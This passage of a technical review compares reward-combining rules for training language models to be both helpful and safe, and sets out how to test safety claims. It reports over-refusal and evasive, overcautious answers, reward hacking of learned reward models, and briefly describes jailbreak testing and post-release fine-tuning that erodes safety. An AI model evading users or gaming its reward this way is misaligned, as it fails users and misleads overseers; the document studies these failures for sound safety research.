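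On malicious prompts about illicit activity, however, the safe-completion model in the controlled pair was slightly less safe than the refusal-trained one. Yuan and colleagues think the extra failures are probably minor. The product reward would tend to produce this pattern, because it lets extra helpfulness make up for a small violation, but the new examples in the first stage of training could also have caused it.

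The controlled experiment therefore compares the whole safe-completion method with refusal training. It doesn't isolate the effect of multiplying the two scores instead of adding them, because the control was rewarded for refusing correctly and no model was trained on the sum. On OpenAI's scales, a sum would also rank the clearest cases correctly. A full answer that severely violates the policy would score 1 + 0 = 1, less than even a curt refusal at 0.1 + 1 = 1.1. The sum and the product disagree on some partial violations, such as Response A in the fireworks example, and the experiment doesn't measure how much those cases matter.

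### The log-sigmoid sum against a tuned weighted sum

Wang and colleagues ran a cleaner test of the combining rule, changing only how they combined the scores and keeping the reward models, starting model and training algorithm the same. They trained PaLM-2-XXS, a small Google model. For the control, they tried nine weighted sums, with between 10% and 90% of the weight on helpfulness, and kept the one that did best.

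A response counted as a win if it beat the starting model's median response on both helpfulness and harmlessness. The judge was a larger model that had been trained on the same kind of preference data but had not been used to optimise the policy.

The log-sigmoid sum won more often than the other rule, both in reinforcement learning and when the researchers picked the best of up to 191 candidates. Picking among candidates involves no further training, so the difference in that case comes from how the two rules rank responses. The log-sigmoid sum also did better when the policy had moved only a short way from its starting model, before over-optimisation began. Wang and colleagues attribute these gains mainly to the rule acting as a logical AND. Over-optimisation then widened the gap as the policy moved further from the starting model.

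The distribution of scores supports this explanation. A response's two scores tended to be similar with the log-sigmoid sum, but one was often much higher than the other with the weighted sum.

However, the measure of success favours the log-sigmoid sum. In the experiment with candidates, the researchers used the median as the reference for both qualities, so the sum ranks responses by their estimated chance of beating the median on both, which is what the test measures. The test is reasonable for a developer who wants both qualities, but a response can beat the median for harmlessness and still be unsafe. The test also doesn't distinguish a slightly substandard response from a dangerous one.

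Two other features of the experiment limit what it can show about safety. The reinforcement learning used prompts only from the helpfulness dataset, so it probably included few requests for harmful answers. The judge was trained on data similar to that used for the reward models, so it may share some of their mistakes.

### The Inada transformation on a small model

Maura-Rivero and colleagues also compared their rule with a plain sum of the helpfulness and harmlessness scores. They trained a control policy on the sum and another policy on the Inada version. Both policies and both reward models started from Gemma 2B, a Google model with 2 billion parameters. A larger model, Gemma 2 27B, compared the two policies' answers.

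The judge preferred the transformed model in 75% of harmlessness comparisons and 52% of helpfulness comparisons, not counting ties. But 55% of the harmlessness comparisons were ties, so the transformed model won about 34% of all harmlessness comparisons and the control won about 11%.

The researchers then removed the double penalty below the threshold and the logarithm above it, one at a time.

| Version | Harmlessness wins | Harmlessness ties | Helpfulness wins | Helpfulness ties |
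|---|---|---|---|---|
| Double penalty and logarithm | 75% | 55% | 52% | 19% |
| Logarithm only | 88% | 82% | 7% | 45% |
| Double penalty only | 65% | 52% | 60% | 16% |

Win rates exclude ties. With the logarithm alone, the model became evasive, and its helpfulness win rate was close to zero. The formula doesn't explain why. Without the double penalty, an extra unit of harmlessness never adds more reward than it does in the plain sum, and above the threshold it adds less, so the model had no added incentive to be cautious. Unstable training is one possible cause.

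The version with only the double penalty for low scores had an average win rate of 62.5% across the two qualities, nearly as high as the full version's 63.5%. Most of the advantage over the plain sum therefore seems to come from this steeper penalty, and little from diminishing returns on high scores.

The control was also weak, because the researchers searched for good settings for the transformation but didn't tune the weights in the sum. Putting more weight on harmlessness might have closed some of the gap. Some of the control's answers were bad. When a user asked how to check whether a surge protector still worked, the control's answer was a request for clarification, a smiley face and a statement that it was not a doctor. The transformed model's answer was to plug the device in and see if it lit up. The experiment shows that the transformation can prevent this kind of reward hacking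 in a small model, but a well-tuned sum might also have done so.

### A product without reinforcement learning

Zhang and colleagues built a product into a supervised method called BFPO, which trains directly on pairs of responses. For each pair, it sets a target for how much training should favour the more helpful response:

| Which responses are safe | Target for the more helpful one |
|---|---|
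| Only the more helpful one | +1 |
| Both | +0.5 |
| Neither | −0.5 |
| Only the less helpful one | −1 |

A negative target makes training favour the less helpful response, so if both responses are unsafe, the model learns to prefer the one that helps the user less.

The targets come from a reward of the form (safety + average safety) × (helpfulness + ½), with a further shift to separate pairs of unsafe responses. Helpfulness is the chance that people find a response more helpful than the policy's other responses. The added terms keep the reward above zero, which weakens the protection against trading safety for helpfulness. If half of the policy's responses to a prompt are safe, an unsafe response that always wins on helpfulness scores 0.5 × 1.5 = 0.75 before the shift, the same as a safe response that always loses (1.5 × 0.5).

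The researchers fine-tuned Mistral-7B, an open model, with several methods. They measured helpfulness with AlpacaEval 2.0, in which a language model judges answers to ordinary instructions. To measure safety, they gave the models prompts designed to elicit harmful content and counted the responses that a classifier judged harmless.

| Training | Helpfulness | Harmless responses |
|---|---|---|
| DPO, helpfulness data only | 11.0 | 62.9% |
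| DPO, safety data only | 4.3 | 96.9% |
| DPO, mixed data | 14.7 | 39.7% |
| IPO, mixed data | 13.2 | 89.8% |
| Reinforcement learning with several rewards | 10.8 | 64.9% |
| BFPO | 13.3 | 95.2% |
| BFPO without the shift or balanced batches | 15.6 | 88.8% |

The comparison with reinforcement learning provides little evidence about products and sums. It used one publicly available reward model for both qualities, and Zhang and colleagues suspect that the model's scores didn't distinguish good responses from bad ones well enough. Using one model for two goals can also reduce accuracy. In *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, Tanwar and Atanasova (2026) trained reward models for helpfulness, harmlessness or both, and the combined models often did worse than those with a single goal. Neurons that promoted one quality often suppressed the other, although the two goals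 also shared many neurons.

The best available control for BFPO is IPO, a relative of DPO. Like BFPO, IPO trains towards a target, but it uses the same target for every pair. BFPO was as helpful as IPO and produced about 5 percentage points more harmless responses. However, BFPO also drew equal numbers of examples from the safety and helpfulness data in each batch. With neither this balancing nor the shift in its targets, BFPO was about as safe as IPO and more helpful. The product-based targets thus seem to have helped, but much of the improvement in safety came from other parts of the method.

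BFPO had a larger advantage when the researchers used it to make an existing chat assistant safer. They collected 1,500 prompts that had drawn harmful responses from Zephyr-7B-beta, a version of Mistral-7B trained for helpfulness. BFPO raised the model's share of harmless responses from 62.9% to 88.8%, while DPO raised it to 74.4% and IPO to 72.8%. BFPO also scored highest for helpfulness, at 14.4 compared with 13.1 for both DPO and IPO.

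### Dropping responses on which the rewards disagree

Some recent methods leave the reward scores alone and change how training uses them. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *GD2PO*, start from GDPO. If a response is above average for helpfulness and below average for safety, its two separately standardised advantages partly cancel. The strict version of their method drops every such response from the update. A softer version calculates

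> consistency = |A₁ + A₂| / ( |A₁| + |A₂| )

where A₁ and A₂ are the weighted advantages for the two rewards. This equals 1 if they have the same sign and 0 if they cancel exactly. In the helpfulness and safety experiments, the softer version dropped responses with a consistency of 0.8 or less. Both versions also make smaller updates on prompts where they drop many responses.

Under the strict version, a response earns credit only if neither of its scores is below the group's average. This resembles a conjunctive rule, but it has a serious drawback: training can fail to push the policy away from responses that score poorly on safety. Suppose a response has an advantage of +0.5 for helpfulness and −2 for safety. These add up to −1.5, so GDPO would make the response less likely. But its consistency is 1.5/2.5 = 0.6, so both versions of the new method drop it.

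Liu and colleagues trained two models on ordinary instructions and tested them on three sets of prompts. The averages across the three sets are:

| Method | Llama 3.2 3B, helpfulness / safety | Qwen2.5 7B, helpfulness / safety |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO on a weighted sum | 5.17 / 6.34 | 4.87 / 5.98 |
| GDPO | 5.22 / 6.30 | 5.06 / 6.14 |
| Strict filter | 5.27 / 6.35 | 5.16 / 6.24 |
| Softer filter | 5.22 / 6.34 | 5.15 / 6.19 |

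The strict filter had the highest average for both qualities on both models, but on Llama its gain in safety over the weighted sum was only 0.01. On the test prompts from the Peking group's safety dataset, the weighted sum was very slightly safer. The gains on Qwen were larger. The same reward models supplied the scores in training and testing, so some of the improvement could be over-optimisation.

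The researchers also measured how often the two rewards disagreed about a response. When they trained models to use software tools, disagreement tended to peak and then decline, but disagreement between the helpfulness and safety rewards persisted throughout training.

### Changing the update instead of the reward

Each reward has a gradient, the direction in which changing the model's parameters raises that reward fastest. Training on a weighted sum of rewards follows the weighted sum of their gradients, which can raise one reward while lowering another. Suppose a model had only two parameters, with a helpfulness gradient of (3, 0) and a safety gradient of (−1, 1). With equal weights, their sum is (2, 1). A small step in that direction improves helpfulness but reduces safety, because the change in safety is proportional to (2 × −1) + (1 × 1) = −1.

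Multiple-gradient descent avoids this by finding the shortest weighted average of the gradients. In the example, this average puts about 29% of the weight on helpfulness and is roughly (0.18, 0.71). A small step along it improves both rewards by the same amount. If its length is zero, no direction improves both rewards, and training stops.

This guarantee applies only to average rewards at each step of training, and doesn't ensure that the final model is safe. A model that answers dangerous questions in full may have no way to become safer without losing some helpfulness. In that case, multiple-gradient descent would stop, because it never accepts a loss in one reward to improve the other.

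Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) adapted the method for language models in *Gradient-Adaptive Policy Optimization* (GAPO). They divide each gradient by its length, or by its squared length, before looking for the shortest vector. They do this so that a reward with a longer gradient improves faster, since they take it to have more room for improvement. To save memory, they choose the direction using only the gradients of the model's last layer, so the guarantee is only approximate for the whole model.

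They fine-tuned a version of Mistral-7B with the reward and cost models from Safe RLHF and used those same models to score the results. These are the scores on the Peking group's test prompts:

| Training | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Harmless responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 2.33 | 1.78 | 69.2% |
| Helpfulness only | 9.52 | −11.77 | 38.9% |
| Safety only | −7.21 | 13.05 | 99.5% |
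| Safe RLHF | 5.02 | 1.83 | 68.4% |
| Multiple-gradient descent | 7.34 | 5.94 | 79.6% |
| GAPO, divided by length | 7.48 | 7.92 | 83.8% |
| GAPO, divided by squared length | 7.67 | 6.81 | 82.2% |

GAPO did better than Safe RLHF on both helpfulness and harmlessness, but Safe RLHF's safety constraint was easy to meet. Harmlessness here is the negative of cost, and the starting model's average cost was −1.78, already below the limit of zero. Li and colleagues suspect that the weight on safety fell quickly and that training mostly optimized helpfulness. The constraint was met even though about 32% of the responses were still harmful. A stricter limit would have been a fairer test, and Dai and colleagues used −3 in their later rounds of Safe RLHF.

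The researchers also compared a variant of GAPO with ordinary weighted sums at four weight settings. The variant usually did better when the weights were close to equal, but the weighted sum did slightly better when one quality had 80% of the weight.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives*, apply a related idea to DPO, with one set of preference pairs for each goal. They start from the weighted sum of the gradients and add a correction that favours whichever goal would otherwise improve least. They also cap each goal's share of the correction at the weight the developer gave it. If safety has a weight of 0.2, for example, a share of 0.7 would be reduced to 0.2.

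The cap keeps training close to the developer's priorities, but it also limits how much the method can help when a safety goal is neglected. Chen and colleagues prove that, under standard assumptions, any point their method settles on is also a stationary point of the ordinary weighted loss. The method may find a better stationary point, but the weights still determine which trade-offs it can end on. The researchers report consistently better trade-offs than existing methods on summarisation and safety tasks with Qwen 3, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 models.

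### Over-refusal

Training on safety alone can make a model refuse many requests it could have answered safely, which is called over-refusal. In the GAPO experiment, the model trained only for safety refused most prompts. In the BFPO experiment, a model trained with DPO on safety data alone scored 4.3 for helpfulness. The model trained with BFPO scored 13.3, and its share of harmless responses was only 1.7 percentage points lower.

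Rewarding harmlessness can also lead a model to evade questions without refusing outright. When Wang and colleagues trained a policy on the raw harmlessness score alone, it increasingly told users to talk to a therapist, a lawyer or another professional, whatever they had asked. The log-sigmoid transformation substantially reduced this.

The best evidence that safe-completion training avoids over-refusal is that helpfulness on benign prompts rose slightly in OpenAI's controlled experiment. Helpfulness also rose overall on the 620 biology prompts, which included harmless questions that looked dangerous. But vague or incomplete answers lower a helpfulness score as refusals do, so neither result directly measures how often the model refused harmless requests.

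In Li and colleagues' experiment, Safe RLHF left the model about as harmful as before, although they repeat the criticism that it makes models too cautious. Whether a constraint makes a model too cautious or not cautious enough therefore depends heavily on the threshold and the starting model.

### The comparisons side by side

None of these experiments compared a sum, a product, a minimum and a constraint on the same chat model. The GD²PO and gradient experiments included no product, minimum or soft minimum. Each pair of figures in the table gives the new method first and the control second.

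| Study | Model | Rule or method | Control | Safety | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yuan and colleagues, controlled pair | Similar to o4-mini | Product | Refusal training | 90% / 87% rated safe by people | Preferred in 53% / 30% |
| Yuan and colleagues, released models | GPT-5 Thinking | Product | o3 | 90% / 85% rated safe by people | Preferred in 56% / 32% |
| Wang and colleagues | PaLM-2-XXS | Log-sigmoid sum | Best of nine weighted sums | More responses beat the median on both qualities | Same joint measure |
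| Maura-Rivero and colleagues | Gemma 2B | Inada transformation of harmlessness | Untuned sum | Won 75%, ties excluded | Won 52%, ties excluded |
| Zhang and colleagues | Mistral-7B | Product with added constants | IPO on mixed data | 95.2% / 89.8% harmless | 13.3 / 13.2 |
| Liu and colleagues | Qwen2.5 7B | GD²PO, strict filter | GDPO | 6.24 / 6.14 | 5.16 / 5.06 |
| Li and colleagues | Mistral-7B | GAPO, divided by length | Safe RLHF | 83.8% / 68.4% harmless | 7.48 / 5.02 |
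| Chen and colleagues | Qwen 3, Llama 3, Gemma 3 | Capped gradient correction | Existing multi-objective methods | Better trade-off reported | Better trade-off reported |

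## How a claim of protection is tested

The chat-model experiments used different starting models, prompts and graders, so nobody can rank the combining rules by comparing their published results. A developer who wants to know whether a rule protects safety needs a test built for that question, and must first specify which kind of protection the rule should provide.

The developer can determine from the training logs whether a response with a low safety score was ever favored over a safe one, by collecting the responses that training made more likely and counting those with low safety scores. Testing a claim about the rate of unsafe responses requires a large sample of prompts like those users will send. Testing a claim about actual safety requires that sample as well as graders that were not used in training.

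### A fair baseline

The control should be a weighted sum, trained from the same starting model with the same data and reward models. Lu and Jiang (2026), in *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment*, show why the starting model has to match. They trained models for accuracy, conciseness and clarity using nine existing methods, including a weighted sum, a Lagrangian and a smoothed worst-case rule related to the soft minimum. On Qwen2.5-1.5B, eight of the nine improved conciseness and clarity but lost accuracy, and the ninth failed to learn. On Qwen3-1.7B, the same method failed to learn again, but only the weighted sum lost accuracy. A developer who tested only one of these models would conclude either that the choice of method hardly matters or that almost anything beats a weighted sum, depending on the model.

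The control also needs to be run with a range of weights. Li and colleagues calculated exactly, for groups of eight responses, when a weighted sum of the rewards could avoid the shortcut they studied. If real attempts succeeded at least 75% of the time, giving correctness only slightly more weight than the auxiliary reward was enough. Their trained models often collapsed anyway, so a developer can't know in advance how well a tuned sum will do.

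Once the developer has several controls, the comparison should be at equal helpfulness. Suppose the tests gave these made-up results:

| Training | Helpfulness, out of 10 | Unsafe responses |
|---|---|---|
| Sum, 50% of weight on safety | 7.0 | 6% |
| Sum, 70% of weight on safety | 6.4 | 3% |
| Sum, 90% of weight on safety | 5.0 | 1% |
| New rule | 6.7 | 4% |

The new rule's advantage over a weighted sum depends on the weights. Compared with the equal-weight sum, it seems to remove a third of the unsafe responses for a small loss of helpfulness. A sum with about 60% of the weight on safety would probably match the new rule's helpfulness score of 6.7 with about 4.5% of its responses unsafe, so at equal helpfulness the new rule would lower the unsafe share by only about half a percentage point. A new rule usually has settings of its own, and the comparison is fair only if the developer tries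 about as many settings as weights.

Chittepu and colleagues drew this kind of curve for their method of choosing among finished responses, plotting average helpfulness and average cost against λ, the weight on cost. When λ was below the value they had calculated, the average cost exceeded the limit. When λ was above it, the responses met the limit but lost more helpfulness than necessary.

### Graders that took no part in training

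The reward models used in training can't be used to evaluate the result, because the policy may have learned to exploit their mistakes. A different grader avoids that problem but makes its own errors. When Chittepu and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini rate responses for helpfulness and harmlessness, the two ratings had a correlation of 0.73. The correlation was only 0.13 for scores from a separate pair of reward and cost models from the Peking group. GPT-4o-mini's ratings also barely changed with λ, while the scores from those models showed a large improvement in safety.

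Chittepu and colleagues conclude that GPT merges helpfulness and safety into one overall judgment, and they recommend measuring the trade-off with the separate models. This is plausible, but the Peking group also supplied the preference data used to train the reward and cost models that selected the responses. The separate models may therefore share some of those models' mistakes, and only human ratings could show which grader was right.

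Published comparisons with human labels show that automatic judges err in different directions. In *SARSteer* (2025), which tests a safety method for models that take audio input, people labelled 500 responses. The automatic judge missed 3 of the 186 unsafe ones and wrongly flagged 43 of the 314 safe ones. The judge in *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* (2025) was too lenient, missing 26 harmful responses in a sample of 270. The paper reports a false negative rate of 9.6%, but this is a share of all 270 responses. Its other figures imply that about 195 were harmful, so the judge missed about 13% of the harmful ones.

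With such a check in hand, a developer can correct the measured rate:

> true rate = (flagged rate − false-alarm rate) / (1 − miss rate − false-alarm rate)

The *SARSteer* judge had a false-alarm rate of 13.7% and a miss rate of 1.6%. It would therefore flag about 14% of a perfectly safe model's responses as unsafe. If it flagged 20% of a model's responses, the unsafe rate after correcting for both errors would be about 7%.

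A judge this strict could overstate the method's benefit, although *SARSteer* argues that it can only understate the benefit. The judge tended to flag safe answers that discussed a dangerous topic, so a method that replaced such answers with short refusals would lower the flagged rate without making the model any safer.

The correction works only if the grader makes errors at the same rates on every model in the comparison. *A Coin Flip for Safety* gives reason to doubt that it does. On a set balanced between harmful and harmless responses, one judge correctly classified 45% of Llama-3.1-8B's responses to unmodified harmful requests and 58% of a larger Gemma model's. Adding judges didn't reliably help, because on some requests all the judges agreed on the wrong answer. A developer should therefore have people label a random sample of responses from each model, without telling them which model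 wrote each one. The sample should include responses that the automatic grader passed, because any violations it missed would be among them.

### What an average leaves out

A low overall violation rate can hide a serious weakness in one category. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues, 2025) uses SORRY-Bench, which contains ten unsafe requests in each of 44 categories, such as terrorism, self-harm and unqualified medical advice. A model that fulfilled half of the requests in one category and none in the others would have an overall violation rate of only 1.1%.

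Reporting the worst category solves this, but a category can look bad by chance. If a model had a true violation rate of 5% in every category, there would be a 98% chance that at least one category showed two or more violations out of ten. The developer should retest the worst-looking categories with new prompts before drawing a conclusion.

Severity should be measured separately from how often a model fulfills harmful requests. Fraser and colleagues scored their models' hate speech with a tool that estimates how likely a reader is to find a text toxic. Some responses that counted as fulfilling a hateful request were essentially harmless, while others were extremely toxic. After fine-tuning, one model's average toxicity score was about 0.3 out of 1, but its worst outputs scored far higher. A developer can report the share of responses at each level of severity and have people read the worst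 ones.

A model can lower every one of these figures by refusing more often, so the test also needs harmless prompts that sound harmful. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) measured how often 21 models refused harmless prompts and how often they complied with harmful requests. The first rate ranged from 0.26% to 40.70% and had almost no correlation with the second (−0.03), so neither can be used to estimate the other.

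How a grader defines refusal also affects the comparison. *SafeConstellations* (2025) sorts responses into direct answers, direct refusals and indirect refusals, which suggest alternatives without answering the question. *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) uses five levels, from a direct answer to a response that refuses even safe related requests. Such scales matter for a model trained on safe-completions, which may respond to a harmless chemistry question with general advice and a suggestion to consult a professional. A simple test for refusal phrases would count that response as an answer.

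These benchmarks cover the main measures:

| Measure | Benchmark | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| Rate of violations | HarmBench | 400 harmful requests in the original test set, grouped by subject |
| Worst categories | SORRY-Bench | 440 unsafe requests in 44 categories, scored by the share fulfilled |
| Severity | StrongREJECT | 313 harmful requests, with a judge that rates harm from 0 to 1 |
| Over-refusal | OR-Bench | Harmless prompts that sound harmful, scored by the share refused |
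| Disguised requests | WildJailbreak | 2,000 test prompts that try to get around safety training |

A single training run isn't enough to test a claim of protection, because random choices during training affect safety. Fraser and colleagues fine-tuned the same model on the same data with five random seeds. In the most extreme case, the model fulfilled 73% of unsafe requests with one seed and 82% with another. If a new rule beats its baseline by five points with only one run of each, the whole difference could be due to luck.

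Sampling several responses from one trained model doesn't solve this, because it measures only the randomness in that model's answers. *SHARD* (2026) generated responses five times from a fixed model because retraining from several seeds would have cost too much, and it acknowledges that this can't replace retraining. Five training seeds for each rule is a reasonable minimum, with every run's result reported.

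### The optimisation sweep

A test at the end of training measures the model at only one point. A policy can keep gaining reward after its true quality has peaked, so the developer should save the model at intervals and plot each saved version's training score alongside its score from an independent grader. The developer should look for the point where the independent score stops rising while the training score continues to rise.

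*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) compared the training judge's scores with those of an independent judge. Qwen3-8B was trained on medical questions, with GPT-4o mini checking each response against a list of criteria. Every 20 steps, both GPT-4o mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which costs 20 times as much to run, graded the model's responses to HealthBench-Hard, a difficult set of 1,000 medical prompts. Both scores rose at first. The independent judge's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and had fallen below that by step 600, while the training judge's score climbed to 72%.

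The gap between the two judges' scores proves little by itself, because one judge may be stricter. The divergence is better evidence, because a judge that is always too generous by the same amount can't make the other judge's score fall. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that it still isn't conclusive, because the independent judge's errors could change as the policy's style changes.

The sweep can also change whether a method appears to help. Yang and colleagues tried leaving out a random part of the criteria at each training step, so that the policy couldn't rely on any one of them. With about half of the criteria left out, the best score on medical questions was 31.5%, almost the same as without the change. But the average score over steps 400 to 600 was 30.1% with the change and 28.2% without it. On science questions, the late averages were 57.4% with it and 50.4% without. The method would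 therefore mainly help developers who couldn't tell when the score had peaked.

Training steps are a convenient horizontal axis but a poor one for comparing rules, since one rule may change the policy faster than another. KL divergence from the starting model is better. *Better Call Reward* (2026) reports it for a model trained on legal reasoning:

| Training step | KL divergence | Training reward | Accuracy on 84 test cases |
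|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0.0009 | −0.350 | 50% |
| 30 | 0.0020 | −0.342 | 44% |
| 45 | 0.0073 | −0.088 | 33% |

Accuracy fell from the first checkpoint onwards, without the usual rise. That result comes from only 84 cases, but on a larger set of 320, accuracy had dropped by 43 percentage points by the end of training.

*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) notes that under an imperfect reward, true quality can rise and then fall, improve steadily, or decline and then recover, depending on which responses the reward misjudges. According to *Chasing the Tail* (2025), a reward that is wrong about its highest-scoring responses may give acceptable results at a small KL divergence and then fail badly as the divergence grows. The sweep should therefore continue well past where the developer plans to stop.

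Lu and Jiang's work suggests a way to see trouble coming. They prove that in a small training step under a KL penalty,

> change in an average score ≈ step size × covariance of that score with the aggregate

where the covariance is across the policy's responses to each prompt, averaged over prompts. In the fireworks example, suppose the policy gives Response A (safety 0.2) and Response B (safety 0.6) equally often. The average of helpfulness and safety ranks A slightly higher, so its covariance with safety is −0.0025 and the next step makes the policy less safe. The covariance of the product with safety is +0.013, so training on the product makes it safer.

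The result holds for any bounded score, including one that training doesn't use. A developer could have an independent grader score a sample of responses for safety and calculate the covariance of those scores with the aggregate. If the covariance turned negative, safety as judged by that grader would be about to fall. Lu and Jiang didn't use the law this way.

The sweeps by Yang and colleagues and in *Better Call Reward* measured medical and legal quality. To test a claim about safety, the developer would plot independently measured rates and severity of violations alongside helpfulness, for both the new rule and the weighted sums.

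### Unfamiliar and adversarial prompts

Prompts from the same source as the training data show how well a model learned from that data, but users will ask other things. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) tests more broadly, using HarmBench, StrongREJECT and WildJailbreak, whose prompts are unlike those in training, and pairs of harmless and harmful prompts on the same subject. One classifier measures how often responses contain unsafe content, and another measures how often the model refuses. The pairs are especially useful because a model that has merely learned to avoid a subject will refuse both prompts.

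*Safety for Whom?* also averages the unsafe rates on the harmful benchmarks. In a simple average, the 313 prompts in StrongREJECT count as much as the 2,000 in WildJailbreak, so a developer should report each benchmark's result as well as the average.

Adversarial tests search for ways around a model's safety training. Testers may rephrase a request, have another model refine it over several attempts, or sample many responses. They usually count an attack as successful if the judge flags even one response as harmful, so longer searches produce more false alarms. *A Coin Flip for Safety* describes a case in which the attack that relied on heavy sampling had the highest success rate of those tested. It had the lowest after the researchers multiplied each rate by the share of flagged responses that people also found harmful.

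The ranking of two rules for combining rewards could reverse in the same way. The developer should give the testers equal time and the same number of attempts against each model, collect several flagged responses for each request, and have people confirm them. The testers should also search for new attacks against each model, because prompts that worked on the baseline may fail on the new model for trivial reasons.

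### After further fine-tuning

Other developers often fine-tune a released model. A rule for combining rewards has no influence at that stage unless the training also includes a safety reward. The test should therefore include fine-tuning the new model and its baseline on the same harmless data, then measuring safety again.

Fraser and colleagues fine-tuned a small Llama model and a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on about 14,600 ordinary instructions from each of two datasets, with all safety-related questions removed. In every case, the models fulfilled substantially more unsafe requests afterwards. When the researchers instead trained the Llama model on its own answers to the same questions, its safety declined much less. This suggests that the decline comes more from unfamiliar content or style in the new answers than from fine-tuning itself.

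Fine-tuning on very little data can damage a model's safety training. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) fine-tuned safety-trained models on only 100 harmless examples. Choosing the examples whose gradients conflicted least with safety training did less damage than choosing at random, but attacks still succeeded more than 52% of the time under every form of safety training the study compared. Although each figure averages only two seeds, the effect is large.

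*From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) summarises several proposed explanations for why later training can easily undo safety training. Safety training may mainly change the first few words of a response, or it may depend on a small share of the model's parameters.

Whoever does the later fine-tuning can prevent some of the loss of safety. Alssum, Itani and colleagues (2025), in *Unforgotten Safety*, treat this loss as forgetting and borrow methods for teaching a model new tasks without erasing old ones. Their most successful method stores some unsafe prompts and the safety-trained model's raw outputs for them, then penalises the squared difference between those outputs and the model's current ones during fine-tuning. Across three models and three tasks (maths, sentiment classification and code), attacks succeeded less often after this than after ordinary fine-tuning. A developer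 who releases a model's parameters can't make others use the method, so the test should also include ordinary fine-tuning.

### A pass-or-fail test with a stated confidence

All these measurements come from samples, and a model may do well on a sample by luck. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues, 2025) addresses this with HC-RLHF, a method that keeps Safe RLHF's constraint on average cost and adds a final test that the model can fail.

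The developer first splits the prompts into a training set and a test set. Training maximises helpfulness under a deliberately pessimistic limit:

> average cost + K · (standard deviation of cost) ≤ threshold

The factor K is larger when the training batches or the test set is small. The extra margin is there because training checks the limit many times on the same prompts, which makes a model look safer than it is.

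The finished model then answers the test prompts, and the cost model scores the answers. With m test prompts, an average cost c and a standard deviation s, the model passes if

> c + t · s / √m ≤ threshold

where t comes from Student's t distribution and depends on the confidence the developer wants. If the model fails, the algorithm returns no model at all, and the developer can go back to an earlier one.

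Suppose a model's average cost is −0.5, the standard deviation is 10, the threshold is 0 and the required confidence is 90%. With 4,000 test prompts, the upper confidence bound on the average cost is about −0.3, so the model passes. With 100 prompts, the bound is about +0.8, so the same model fails because the sample is too small.

The procedure has at most a 10% chance of returning a model whose true average cost exceeds the threshold, if its assumptions hold. The test prompts must be independent of one another and of training, and future prompts must come from the same distribution. The sample average must also be close to normally distributed. This is usually reasonable for large samples, but less so if rare responses have very high costs, because the test set may contain none of them.

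Even then, the guarantee covers only a learned cost model's average score, which can hide a few severe failures. Unlike Safe RLHF, HC-RLHF trains its cost model on comparisons alone, so a score of zero doesn't mark the boundary between safe and harmful answers. A developer would have to check the threshold against human labels.

The experiments with HC-RLHF were consistent with its theoretical guarantee. Chittepu and colleagues ran it 30 times on Qwen2-1.5B with 1,000 prompts, allowing a 10% chance of failure, and it never returned a model that broke the limit. If the runs were independent, 30 successes are just enough to show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 10%. The runs may not be independent, because the researchers resampled one dataset to produce them.

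A second experiment, on Llama 3.2 3B, tested five thresholds from 0 to −12. HC-RLHF met all of them, while Safe RLHF missed the two strictest, −9 and −12. Each method was run only once at each threshold. When GPT-4 compared the two methods' answers to 100 unseen prompts, it preferred HC-RLHF for helpfulness in 55 cases and Safe RLHF in 30. For harmlessness, the figures were 46 and 29.

### No failures in 3,000 prompts

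A developer who can label each response as a violation or not needs no cost model for the final test. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent prompts is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance is 5%:

> (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/3000) ≈ 0.001

If a model has no failures in 3,000 prompts, the upper bound on its failure rate is about 0.1%. For large samples with no failures, the bound is roughly 3 divided by the number of prompts, so a bound of 0.01% would take about 30,000 prompts without a failure. Three failures in 3,000 prompts would raise the bound to about 0.26%.

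A bound of 0.1% allows up to 1,000 violations in a million such prompts, and it does not measure how severe they would be. If the 3,000 prompts were 300 requests, each phrased in ten ways, the developer might have little more than 300 independent observations and a bound of about 1%. Sampling ten responses to each of 300 prompts has the same weakness.

The bound applies only to prompts like those in the sample. A test on ordinary traffic doesn't bound the failure rate against someone searching for a weakness, and a model that is fine-tuned further needs a new test. The bound also depends on the grader. If the grader misses half of all violations at random, the bound on the true rate is about 0.2%. If it always misses one kind of violation, the test gives no bound for that kind.
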